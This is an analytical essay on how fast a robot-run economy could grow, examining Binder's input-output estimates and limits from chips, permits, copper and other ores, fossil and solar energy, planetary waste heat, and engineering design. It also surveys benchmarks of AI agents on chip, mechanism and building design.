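All three estimates fall between about six months and a little over two years, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they all assume that AI can already do the work and reason about robot prices and wages in much the same way. Binder also thanks Davidson for his comments and cites Davidson and Hadshar's work as support. Davidson and Hadshar published through the research organisation Forethought, and Moorhouse interviewed Binder about his series on Forethought's podcast. The input-output tables are the main independent evidence. The Autofac's designer also started from a copying time of a year, but that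 was his own estimate.

### Dollars in place of tonnes

Binder's tables measure inputs in dollars, not in physical quantities such as tonnes of ore. High or low prices don't by themselves distort the estimate. If the price of steel doubled, carmakers would spend twice as much on steel per car, but steelmakers would need half as much plant per dollar of steel, so the two changes would cancel out. The same happens in the two-industry example if we measure energy in units half the size. A machine then takes 0.6 of the new units to make, and each new unit of yearly output needs one machine, so seven machines still make six machines a year.

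One line in the tables can cover many different goods. A fast-growing economy may need precision lathes, which may take far more capital to make than the average machine tool in the table. More detailed tables have so far given higher growth rates. The American free-labour rate is 0.54 with 45 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. This suggests that averaging has hidden fast industries more than slow ones, though the trend may not hold with thousands of industries.

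The figures for capital are also coarser than those for purchases. They cover only about 70 groups of industries, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that every industry in a group uses the same amount of capital per dollar of output. That ratio cut growth from 86 to 55 per cent in the two-industry example. If an essential industry needs several times as much capital as the rest of its group, the model would not reflect that. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, so for goods that Americans mostly import, a few domestic producers represent the whole supply.

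The method has a good record in ordinary conditions. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed it, used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel America would need in 1950. According to Binder, he was right to within a couple of per cent. But that forecast covered moderate changes over five years. Raising machinery's share of output sixteenfold is a much larger change, and some costs would surely change with it.

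### Chip plants and other scarce machines

One reader of Binder's series objected that the most advanced chips might be the main obstacle. Chip plants are complex and take a long time to build, so doubling their output every year with present technology could be difficult even with enormous spending. The shortage might appear only in the fourth doubling, after firms had used up every easy way to make more chips.

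In a reply as djbinder, Binder distinguished between growth from today's equipment and growth in an economy that has already adapted. In the adapted economy, chips need only a small share of all capital, and slow construction can be allowed for by starting more plants earlier. He doubted that chips would hold back the initial build-out either, but said he had not studied this in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger industry.

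His reply is convincing for the adapted economy. At a growth rate of 0.59, an average delay of four years makes capital about ten times as expensive. This is similar to Binder's test in which computing and robots both cost ten times as much. In that test, the economy still doubled in 18 months with emergency use of plant. The delay also adds less to the cost of capital as growth slows.

The reply is weaker for the first few years. Binder's later calculations include the time it takes to build equipment but not the years customers may wait in a queue for it. That makes sense in a steady state, where suppliers have had time to expand, but not during a boom, when they can't keep up with orders. If robots need a certain kind of chip and output of that chip can grow by only 30 per cent a year, the number of robots can't grow faster than that for long, however quickly steel output grows. Firms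 could first divert chips from other uses, and they might then redesign the robots to use older kinds, which another reader expected to be much easier to produce in bulk.

How serious this would be depends mainly on how much computing a robot needs. Binder's model has about 20 million robots after four years. If each uses as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, around the clock, they need about 670,000 servers. These would cost $280 billion, compared with $600 billion for the robots' bodies. If each robot needs a hundred times as much computing, the servers would cost $28 trillion, and chips would almost certainly limit growth. Binder accepts that much greater computing needs would slow growth considerably, but expects the cost of running AI to fall before long.

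Other specialised machines seem less worrying. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how long each industry's capital takes to produce enough of its own product to replace itself, including what its suppliers use. Machine-tool makers need about 29 days and iron and steel mills 18. So the industries that build most factory equipment could expand quickly if they had staff, buildings and power. But the machine-tool figure is an average, and a rare grinder could still take a year to make.

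### Who would want so much

Another reader asked who would buy all the cars if production kept doubling, since people must eventually want each product. If owners had nothing to gain from more output, they would stop reinvesting, and the growth rate would fall regardless of what the machines could produce.

Output could double several times before that happens. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. That estimate doesn't include new things people might want once production is cheap. But poor people's needs only count as demand if someone pays for them, and robots could leave many people with less income than they have now.

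Competition could keep owners investing even if consumers were satisfied. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder imagines two countries of equal size that could grow at a rate of 0.80. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second. A government that feared its neighbour, or a company that feared its rivals, would find that difference hard to ignore. Competition is a strong reason to expect high investment, but it would direct much of the output towards weapons and factories rather than bridges and houses.

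Growth doesn't require extreme saving. In Binder's detailed model of the transition, electricity still doubles in under six years if people reinvest only a fifth of output, assuming no delays. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent doesn't speed up the first doubling, because the machine-building industries can't expand any faster. Consumption therefore affects how fast the economy grows after a few years much more than whether growth starts.

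### Slow adoption and permits

Companies may take years to adopt robots that already work. Binder argues that this would delay the growth without stopping it, and that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects firms to adopt AI workers more easily than they adopted earlier machines, because an AI worker would fit into an existing job as a skilled employee does.

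This is persuasive if adoption is slow only the first time. A firm that spends three years learning to run a robot factory doesn't need another three for its second. But some obstacles recur with every doubling. Applications for permits and grid connections, for example, would double along with the economy. Owners could apply years in advance, so the wait for each permit might add little delay. A limit on the number of permits would be harder to get around. If officials can approve only 100 large sites a year, the economy can add only 100 a year, and growth becomes linear instead of exponential.

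Governments could automate the approvals, relax the rules or allow thousands of factories on one site, but they might also refuse. Binder argues that a ban would be hard to maintain, because the robots would move to a more permissive state or country, which would soon be much richer. A country with a hundredth of America's industry would catch up in under eight years if its industry doubled every 14 months while America's stood still. But it would first have to import machine tools and chips, and the countries that make them could restrict exports.

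Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on an online forum, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said "very little about its likelihood". That is a fair criticism, and Binder himself says that economists who forecast slow growth may be right, but only because full automation may not happen. His tables make it hard to argue that steelworks and machine shops are too slow to support a doubling every year or two, but they contain no evidence about when robots will be able to run those plants or whether governments will approve the sites.

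## Whether ores, energy and land would suffice

Nearly all the copper that people have ever mined is still in use. To double its stock of wires, pipes and motors, an economy would have to mine as much copper as has been mined in all of history. At the pace Binder calculates, it would do this every year or two. He allows for poorer ores and more expensive fuel by assuming that mines and wells need twice as much equipment. This allowance is probably enough for metals, but not for a switch from fossil fuels to solar power.

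### Poorer ores

Copper ore now contains about 0.5 per cent copper, down from about 2 per cent in 1900, so miners dig and crush 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. At half that grade they would need 400 tonnes. The mill then separates out a concentrate with about 30 per cent copper, whatever the grade of the ore, so smelting costs stay the same. If smelting a tonne of metal costs s, and mining and milling it costs m at today's grade G₀, then a tonne from ore of grade G costs

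s + m × G₀/G

If mining and milling make up half the cost, halving the grade raises the total cost by 50 per cent. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites a 2015 study of 34 metals by Fizaine and Court, which found that halving the grade raises the energy per tonne by about 52 per cent. Very poor ore can cost more than the formula predicts, because mills have to grind it finer to free the mineral.

The formula fails completely at what the geologist Brian Skinner called the mineralogical barrier. In ore, scarce metals such as copper and nickel form their own grains, which a mill can separate from the rock. In ordinary rock, single atoms of the metal sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and extracting them requires breaking down the rock chemically, which takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. For copper, the barrier is at a grade of about 0.1 per cent. Iron and aluminium have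 no such barrier because they are main ingredients of common rocks.

Binder estimates how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would need if the economy were 2, 5 or 10 times its present size.

| Metal | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | Substitutes and other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Hardly needed |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Clays and coal ash |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Aluminium, optical fibre, plastic pipes |
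| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Nodules on the ocean floor |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Weaker magnets, motors without rare earths |

The best iron ores are only about twice as rich as the worst, so iron never becomes much harder to mine. Electricity limits aluminium production, since smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours. Nickel is more difficult because very little of it is in rich deposits. The ocean floor holds a lot of nickel, but nobody had mined it commercially by 2025, and the international rules for doing so were unfinished.

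Dysprosium, which helps magnets in motors keep their strength when hot, occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium they wanted. Ferrite magnets contain no dysprosium, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size.

Binder wrote this appendix with a lot of help from AI and calls it less polished than his main text, so the nickel and dysprosium figures are only a rough guide.

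### Checking the copper figures

Official estimates for copper support Binder up to about five times today's economy, but not at ten times. He puts all past production at 800 million tonnes. That is consistent with *Copper*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary (Flanagan, 2026), which gives 600 million tonnes up to 2015 and current production of 23 million tonnes a year.

If the copper in use grows in step with the economy, doubling it takes 800 million tonnes of new metal. Known reserves, which companies could mine profitably now, hold 980 million. A fivefold increase takes 3.2 billion tonnes. Geologists have identified only 1.5 billion, so most of the metal would have to come from undiscovered deposits, which Flanagan reports are estimated to hold 3.5 billion. A tenfold increase takes 7.2 billion tonnes, more than the 5 billion in identified and undiscovered deposits combined.

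Binder's figure of 3.3 for a tenfold economy is therefore too low, unless other materials replace much of the copper. He writes that total extraction would by then "exceed" 5 billion tonnes, but his method gives 8 billion. His figure of 2.1 billion tonnes for identified resources includes the 600 million already mined.

These estimates could rise, as they have before. USGS (2026) calls reserves a "working inventory", which companies expand through exploration only as far as their business requires. In 1970 reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since produced about 712 million tonnes, yet reserves have grown to 980 million. Davidson and Hadshar argue more generally that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people economised, found substitutes or improved their mining.

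That record is good evidence against treating a reserve figure as a limit. But geologists and engineers had more than half a century to add to copper reserves, whereas a robot economy might need the next 800 million tonnes within two years. Producing that much would take 35 years at today's rate. Robots could drill test holes much faster than people do, but faster drilling would not raise the ore grade of undiscovered deposits.

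Replacing copper with other materials is a better answer. Aluminium conducts 61 per cent as well as copper of the same thickness and has a third of the density, so an aluminium cable needs a cross-section about 1.6 times as large but weighs about half as much. Most overhead power lines are already aluminium. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large, which is awkward in a robot's wrist but acceptable in a crane. In the United States, 42 per cent of copper goes into buildings and only 7 per cent into industrial machinery. Plastic pipes and aluminium cables can replace much of the copper in buildings.

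More expensive metal would also slow growth only slightly, because mining is a small part of the economy. With emergency use of plant, Binder's growth rate is 0.79 a year after he includes the cost of robots and computing. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times as much equipment, the rate would fall only to 0.75. The decline follows a regular pattern, which extrapolates to about 0.63 at 100 times as much equipment and about 0.22 at 1,000 times. Mining ordinary rock for these metals could therefore slow growth severely, but buyers would surely switch to aluminium first.

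### Oil, gas and coal

Fuel differs from metal because people burn most of it. Binder estimates that about a third of the 1,572 billion barrels of oil extracted so far went into making the buildings and equipment that exist now. Doubling that capital would take another 500 billion barrels, plus whatever people burn in cars, ships and boilers in the meantime, for a total of 700 billion to 1 trillion. Today's technology can recover about 1.5 trillion more barrels.

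So there is enough oil for one doubling. A second would have to add twice as much capital, with only 500 to 800 billion barrels left. Oil shale might supply another trillion barrels or more, but at a very high cost.

| Fuel | Extracted so far | Still recoverable | Needed for 2 times today's capital | Needed for 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (billion barrels) | 1,572 | 1,500 | 700–1,000 | 2,500–3,500 |
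| Gas (trillion cubic metres) | 150 | 790 | 75 | 300 |

Gas would last until the economy was about eight to ten times its present size. Binder writes in one place that it would run out when the economy had about doubled, but his own figures contradict this. Coal would last much longer, since people have extracted about 400 billion tonnes and could recover more than 9,600 billion. Mines would get deeper, and an economy ten times as large might need four times as much equipment for each tonne of coal. Binder considers burning coal on that scale catastrophic for the climate, so the atmosphere would be the limit rather than the coal supply.

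### Growth on solar or nuclear power

Binder also calculated growth rates for an economy that runs entirely on electricity. He assumed that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, which is roughly true when an electric motor replaces an engine. All the rates in the table are based on assumed emergency use of plant and full reinvestment, and they leave out construction delays.

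| Source of energy | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Solar without storage, 2030 costs | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Fossil fuels, with 5 times the equipment for oil and gas | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 22 months |

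Emergency use requires factories to run through the night, which four hours of storage can't support. They could run only in daylight, but each machine would then produce less. Binder acknowledges that a real grid would need more storage, transmission lines and backup than he included, so 0.45 is probably too high for solar equipment like today's.

Binder's growth rate for solar power with batteries is 0.45 a year, lower than the 0.70 he calculates with more expensive mining and fuel, which he says allows for a move to renewable energy. Construction delays like his reduce the solar rate to about 0.40, a doubling every 21 months. If people also save only part of their output, as in his final estimate, the rate falls to about 0.20, or growth of 22 per cent a year. With nuclear power instead of solar, growth is about 25 per cent a year, assuming that reactors take no longer to build than factories.

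Both figures are below the 30 per cent benchmark for explosive growth, although doubling every three to four years would still be extraordinary. An economy could begin on fossil fuels and switch away from them later, but the oil would last only one doubling. Fast growth after that would need better solar equipment or a lot of coal and gas.

### The energy limit on copying

Every self-replicating factory needs energy to make its copy. Suppose it takes e joules to make each kilogram of the factory, from ore to finished machine, and the factory's power supply produces p watts for each kilogram of its total mass. A watt is a joule per second, so producing enough energy for a full copy takes

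T = e/p

seconds. Making a complex machine might take 100 megajoules per kilogram. If the power supply produces 10 watts per kilogram, T is 10 million seconds, or 116 days. At 1 watt per kilogram, it is 3.2 years.

If each new piece starts producing power as soon as it is finished, the mass grows at the rate 1/T and doubles in 0.69 × T, which gives doubling times of 80 days and 2.2 years. Better robots or software cannot bring the doubling time below these limits without changing e or p. The mass must include everything the factory copies, so heavy foundations and rolling mills lower p even if the solar panels are excellent.

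For ordinary metals, e can't be lowered much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses figures of 13 megajoules per kilogram for steel, 37 for copper and 76 for aluminium. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum of about 6.6 for steel and 29 for aluminium, and the best plants already use no more than about twice the minimum for either metal. A factory made mostly of steel would take less than 100 megajoules per kilogram to build, while one full of chips could take more.

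For a power source on its own, T is the energy payback time, the time it takes to produce the energy used to make it. Binder puts this at about a year for current solar panels in large installations, based on studies that add up the energy used at each step of manufacture. His input-output tables give 1.6 years for solar power in an all-electric economy. The two methods agree fairly well, given that one uses data in joules and the other uses data in dollars.

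Comparisons of payback times can mislead because researchers count energy in different ways. Many count a panel's output as the fuel a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which can make the payback time about three times shorter. The relevant output for self-replication is the electricity itself.

A payback time of 1.6 years limits growth to 1/1.6, or about 0.63 a year, even if energy is the only constraint. In the fourth part of Binder's series, which uses somewhat different assumptions from the first, switching from present energy sources to solar cuts his estimated growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48.

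Panels would have to become much lighter to avoid this. Most of a present panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors. Binder designed one to last a year, a plastic film that robots would unroll over the ground and pin down with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square metre and takes 4.1 megajoules per square metre to make. In a sunny place it would deliver an average of 40 watts per square metre, so it would generate the energy used to make it in 28 hours. With batteries, converters and a 1,000-kilometre power line included, this would take ten days. The whole system, including the factories and the time to build them, could double in about 16 days, or in roughly a month with factories like today's.

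No physical law rules out the system, but it is far from being a product. The film uses perovskites, a class of light-absorbing crystals, and perovskite cells have reached 28 per cent efficiency only in the laboratory. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have shown it working only for hundreds of hours. Binder's design, which he developed with Claude's help, is good evidence that sunlight would allow doubling in less than a year, but much weaker evidence that it would allow doubling in 16 days.

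### How many doublings fit on Earth

The whole world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. Sunlight reaches Earth at about 173,000 terawatts, a figure that follows from the yearly total that *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) quotes. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect 30 per cent of this, leaving about 121,000 terawatts for the planet to absorb. Energy use could therefore double

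log₂(121,000/20) = 12.6

times before it matched all absorbed sunlight. The starting figure doesn't have to be exact, since using 18 terawatts instead of 20 adds only 0.15 of a doubling.

The practical limits are lower. At 40 watts per square metre, Binder's film would have to cover 500,000 square kilometres, about the area of Spain, to replace the 20 terawatts the world uses today. Covering all land would produce about 6,000 terawatts but leave no room for farms, forests or cities.

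| Ceiling | Terawatts | Doublings from 20 | Years at 21 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar film on a tenth of all land | 600 | 4.9 | 9 |
| Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1,200 | 5.9 | 10 |
| Solar film on all land | 6,000 | 8.2 | 14 |
| All absorbed sunlight | 121,000 | 12.6 | 22 |

Waste heat limits energy sources other than sunlight. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and heat from coal, uranium or fusion adds to what the Earth absorbs from the sun. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, though dark panels on bright sand absorb more than the sand would.

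A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so an extra 1 per cent of heat raises Earth's temperature by about a quarter of 1 per cent, or 0.7 °C, and an extra 10 per cent raises it by about 7 °C. Melting ice and extra water vapour then add to the warming. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates when waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, which is a much looser limit. By that calculation, energy use could double about 14 times, but *The Kelvin Limit* points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then.

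Davidson and Hadshar also expect energy to set the final limit. They imagine robots made from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, as human bodies are, and calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion of them at 100 watts each. That total of 10,000 terawatts is more than Binder's panels could deliver from all the world's land, and it includes no power for the factories. Nobody knows how to build a robot from those elements, so scarce metals may matter for longer than Davidson and Hadshar suggest.

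Even the lower ceilings would allow a very large economic change. Five doublings would make industry 32 times its present size, and output could rise further if factories used energy more efficiently. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth this century. The figures here are consistent with that view, since energy use growing by 30 per cent a year would take about 16 years to reach 1,200 terawatts. However, growth at that pace on Earth could last only a decade or two.

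### Recycling and industry in space

Recycling can't supply much of the material for fast growth, because there is too little old equipment to recycle. If an economy grows at a rate g and its machines last L years, the machines wearing out today come from the smaller economy of L years ago. Even perfect recycling could then supply only a fraction

e^(−gL)

of the material for new ones. With growth at 0.4 and machines that last ten years, this is less than 2 per cent. Once growth stopped, perfect recycling could supply everything.

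Discarded products supplied only about 7 per cent of the copper used in the United States in 2025, according to Flanagan's figures. Factory offcuts supplied much more, but that metal had not yet gone into a product.

Disposable equipment would depend heavily on recycling. At 1,000 terawatts, Binder's solar power system would contain 884 million tonnes of copper and need replacing every year. If recyclers lost 5 per cent of the copper each time, miners would have to supply 44 million tonnes a year just to maintain the system, almost twice what they produce now. The identified copper would run out when panels covered a little over a quarter of the world's land. Binder's claim that copper would run short only after panels covered most of the land is correct only if miners find and extract all the undiscovered copper as well.

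Industry in space would remove the limits on land and waste heat, but only for activity that stays there. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, which would allow 31 more doublings. Factories in orbit or on the Moon could use this energy and radiate their heat away from Earth. Power sent down to Earth would still warm the planet when people used it.

Resources from space would help little during the first few doublings, when land and sunlight are still plentiful on Earth. The lunar factories that engineers have designed would need chips from Earth, and lunar soil contains far too little copper to count as ore. A bridge needs mainly steel and concrete, and it would make no sense to bring those from the Moon.

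### What would still cost something

The energy needed to make materials sets a minimum price for a robot-built bridge. At 13 megajoules per kilogram, a tonne of steel takes about 3,600 kilowatt-hours to make. That energy costs $360 with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, $36 at 1 cent, and less than $4 at the tenth of a cent that Freitas imagined. Better steelworks could at most halve these figures, so steel can become almost free only if energy also becomes almost free.

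Solar electricity would be slow to reach such prices, because nearly all its cost is equipment. Owning a panel that lasts 25 years costs 9 per cent of its price each year if owners require a return of 5 per cent, and 44 per cent if they require 40, as they might during fast growth. Cheaper panels would offset some of this. The same increase in required return raises the yearly cost of a film that wears out in a year only from 105 to 140 per cent of its price.

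Ore would be cheap at first and become more expensive as the good deposits ran out. An owner who can earn 40 per cent a year from machines has little reason to leave copper in the ground unless its price is rising just as fast, so owners would mine quickly early on. After growth slowed, machine time would be cheap, but sunny land, rich ore and permission to release heat would be scarce. A bridge could still cost very little compared with an engineer's wage, but the land on the riverbank might cost more than the steel.

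## What designing costs

Once robots have made steel and machine time cheap, a larger part of a bridge's price goes to the people who design it. They choose a concept, such as an arch or a suspension bridge, and work out the details down to each bolt. Planners decide how to make the parts and in what order to assemble them. Engineers test prototypes or, for a bridge, scale models and ground samples. They then have to convince officials that the result is safe.

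Robots that only build would cut the cost of prototypes, tooling and the labour in some tests. They wouldn't choose the concept or do the calculations, and they couldn't finish a five-year test in one year.

### A bridge, an airliner, a chip and a drug

The table combines rough design costs with invented numbers of copies.

| Product | Design cost | Copies | Design cost per copy | Main expenses |
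|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | About a tenth of construction cost | 1 | All of it | Engineering, ground surveys, approval |
| Airliner | Over $10 billion | 1,000 | Over $10 million | Engineering, tooling, flight tests, certification |
| Advanced chip | Over $400 million | 10 million | Over $40 | Programming and checking the circuits |
| Drug | $1–3 billion, including failures | 1 billion doses | $1–3 | Clinical trials |

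The chip figure comes from *Design Conductor 2.0*, by Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), who put the whole process at 18 to 36 months for a team of hundreds. They give no source, and their start-up, Verkor, develops AI agents for chip design, so it benefits if people think design is expensive. The other three figures are only commonly quoted orders of magnitude, and individual projects vary widely.

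Cheap robots would directly save little of the chip's design cost. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, a 2023 paper on automated processor design, attributes more than 60 to 80 per cent of design time and resources to programming and checking the circuits. A set of masks, the patterned plates used to print a circuit onto silicon, costs over $30 million for a very advanced process, according to Krishna and colleagues. That is less than a tenth of the total design cost. But designers check so thoroughly partly because a mistake means buying new masks. If masks were cheap, designers could make a trial chip and see whether it worked, although each trial would still take months to manufacture.

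An airliner manufacturer would save more, because it builds several aircraft just for testing and pays for many jigs and moulds. Robots could also make a drug's doses and do much of the laboratory work, but they couldn't supply the patients for a trial or shorten the time it has to follow them. Bridges have no full-size prototypes, so robots would save little on their design beyond the cost of drilling boreholes.

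### Time that robots can't save

A programmer can change a program and test it within seconds, but a new mechanical prototype typically takes one to two months in many industries, according to *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots*. If a product needs six rounds of building and testing, and robots cut the time to build each prototype from 45 days to one, the total building time falls from 270 days to six.

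| Length of each test | Whole project, 45 days to build | Whole project, 1 day to build | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 300 days | 36 days | 88% |
| 60 days | 630 days | 366 days | 42% |
| 1 year | 2,460 days | 2,196 days | 11% |

Robots would therefore speed up the design of a gripper far more than the design of a coating that has to survive a winter outdoors.

More copies can shorten some tests. If a machine runs for n hours without a failure, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 3/n times an hour, provided the failure rate doesn't change with age. Showing that it fails less than once in a million hours therefore takes 3 million hours without a failure, which a thousand copies running day and night would complete in about four months. But this wouldn't show how the machine behaves after 20 years of rust and metal fatigue, because every copy would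 be only four months old.

Waiting also becomes more expensive when growth is fast. At a required return of 5 per cent, a dollar spent ten years before a drug goes on sale has to earn back $1.63. At 60 per cent, the return used earlier for an economy of fast-multiplying machines, it has to earn back $110. Investors would then favour products they could test in weeks, and probably proven designs most of all. Drug research might need public money until growth slowed.

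*Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (2025) describes manual checks against building codes as slow and prone to error, and proposes turning the rules into programs that check a digital model of the building. Such programs could speed up the approval of a standard house, but they would help less with an unusual bridge, where officials have to judge whether the rules cover the danger.

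### What happened when software became free to copy

Copying a program has cost almost nothing for decades, so software shows what can happen when design is nearly the whole cost. Many programs are free. Others sell for far more than the cost of a copy because sales have to cover development, and companies often sell them in packages or by subscription, much as Hanson expected for home factories. Cheap copying didn't reduce spending on development, and American businesses now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in software.

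Markets became concentrated, but sharing also spread. Apple and Google supply the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, partly because developers write for the systems with the most users. But Linux, which anyone may copy and change, runs on all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and Google built Android on it.

The effect on growth was modest and far short of a singularity. Output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3 per cent a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, about twice as fast as in the two decades before, and then slowed again. Computers and software probably caused much of the speedup.

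Software, like cheap computer chips, is good evidence that abundance in one kind of product needn't transform an economy. It is weaker evidence about factories, because a copied factory adds to the stock of machines, while a copied spreadsheet can't make another computer. Software is also a small part of the economy, whereas robots would enter several industries at once.

The lessons about prices apply better to physical goods, though these would still need land and energy, and mistakes in them are harder to correct. Krishna and colleagues point out that designers can't fix a chip by sending out a patch, so they have to find its faults before production. Bridge designers likewise have to find faults before construction.

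### Free designs for hardware

*Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots* describes a free library of robot designs, each with a parts list, 3D models and assembly instructions that a standard robot could follow. The plans for the RepRap printer were also free, but they saved hobbyists only the design cost, and factories that mass-produced printers had the advantage in everything else. Robots that could build from the plans for almost nothing would remove most of that advantage.

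Processors are a more encouraging case. Researchers spent more than a decade developing BOOM, a free design from the University of California, Berkeley, and anyone can now improve it instead of starting again. *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera et al., 2026) describes how AI agents, which are language models that can run software and act on the results, did this. But a free design is less useful when the manufacturing details are secret. Chipmakers keep their advanced production processes confidential, so the agents had to work with data for an older, open process.

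### How well AI systems design

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, gave language models 101 design tasks from nine fields. The best model passed 34 per cent. The highest pass rate was 50 per cent for structures and 29 per cent for mechanical systems, and no model passed any task in analog chip design, which deals with continuously varying signals. By October 2026, *RFChipAgent* (2026) had reported a radio circuit that met every specification in simulation after about two hours of work, at an estimated cost of $156. This was one circuit and a different task, so the two results don't show how fast models are improving.

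Few studies compare AI with engineers on the same work. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight building projects, which involved matters such as energy use and controls rather than whether a building would stand up. The AI agents scored slightly lower than the engineers, but each attempt took nine minutes and cost 58 cents, while the engineers took 8 to 160 hours. The agents needed precise instructions. They averaged 27 out of 100 when given the engineers' original requests, and 75 after another AI model had questioned the engineers and written out the requirements. Deciding exactly what to ask for may therefore be one of the last parts of design that people do.

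Engineers had a much larger lead in a test on an industrial chip. In *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning*, the Nova-Silicon Team (2026) asked AI systems to position 99 large blocks of circuitry. One engineer's earlier layout beat every layout the systems produced. The team was testing its own product, so the product's lead over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needs independent confirmation. But a company has little reason to exaggerate how far its product trails a human. The study covers only one chip, and nobody recorded how long the engineer took.

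Agents do better when they can test many versions automatically. Cui and colleagues took many months to set up their system, which then worked without people and more than doubled BOOM's speed in under a month. They checked the result by running over 30 trillion instructions on reprogrammable chips that imitated the new processor. BOOM started well behind commercial processors, so the agents could probably gain a lot from techniques industry already uses. In *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026), agents solved 48 per cent of a set of chip-programming tasks after one round of testing and practically all of them within 82 rounds.

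Complete chips are harder to judge. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an agent turned a 219-word brief into the layout of a small processor in 12 hours, with performance similar to a cheap Intel processor from 2011. Two months later, a new version designed a more complex AI accelerator in 80 hours. Both are finished designs rather than manufactured chips. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes eleven AI-assisted designs that were sent for fabrication, but mentors and professional engineers finished nine of them, and the paper explicitly doesn't claim that a language model designed a correct chip by itself.

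Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, asked AI agents to design mechanisms such as clamps, winches and alarm clocks, and tested the designs in simulation. The agents had the most trouble getting parts to grip, slide and lock, and the best model solved only five of the 15 most complex tasks. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, gave GPT-6 Astra a stent, a metal mesh tube that holds an artery open. The model could change about 1,650 values in the design but could run only 15 simulations. It reduced the strain in the metal by about a third, and the model fees cost $19.

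The evidence on structures is more limited. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a team of specialised agents analysed frames almost perfectly for one to three cents each, while general-purpose models failed every problem. Analysis means calculating the forces in a frame that somebody has already chosen, which is a small part of designing a bridge.

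| Task | AI result | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight building-engineering projects | 78 out of 100 | Engineers, 84 | Jiang and colleagues |
| Layout of one industrial chip | GPT-6 Astra 31, specialised system 58, out of 100 | Engineer's earlier layout, 92 | Nova-Silicon Team |
| Improving a processor | 2.34 times as fast, with 33% more area | The version people had developed | Cui and colleagues |
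| 46 working mechanisms | GPT-6 Astra solved 22 | No human score | Zhang, Huang and colleagues |
| Reducing strain in a stent | 32% | Industrial optimisation software, about 10% | Starostina and colleagues |
| Analysing 20 frames | 98–100% correct | General-purpose models, 0% | *Automating Structural Analysis* |

### From a drawing to a working machine

A design can have a valid shape and still not work. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) collected 2,400 attempts by eight older models to draw mechanical parts. Only 1,030 produced a valid solid shape, and only 432 of those also met the engineering requirements. *MUSE* (2026), another test of computer-drawn assemblies, warns that parts can fit together correctly without being strong enough to carry a load.

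Simulation catches many of these mistakes if the tests cover everything the machine has to do. GPT-6 Astra produced one working mechanism out of 46 when Zhang, Huang and colleagues gave it only the requirements, eight when it also had simulation tools, and 22 when it received a full set of tests with an explanation of each failure. In one run with the tools but not the full tests, it tested an alarm clock's timekeeping and striker separately and missed a collision between the hour wheel and the alarm lever.

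Tests can also be wrong or too short. *AgentDV* (2026), a system that writes tests for chips, compares each chip with a model of how it should behave, and a mistake in that model can let a faulty chip pass. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), one version of a processor ran normally until the 238th repetition of a test and was slow from then on, so a test of 100 repetitions would have missed the fault.

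*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about real machines. AI agents designed small robots to climb steps, cross gaps or travel along a rope, using toy-like bricks, motors and a 3D-printed part. The first 15 designs that passed in simulation failed all 44 attempts on the real course. Tyres slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted out of mesh. In the simulator, one kind of pin could resist more than five times as much twisting as the real pin could.

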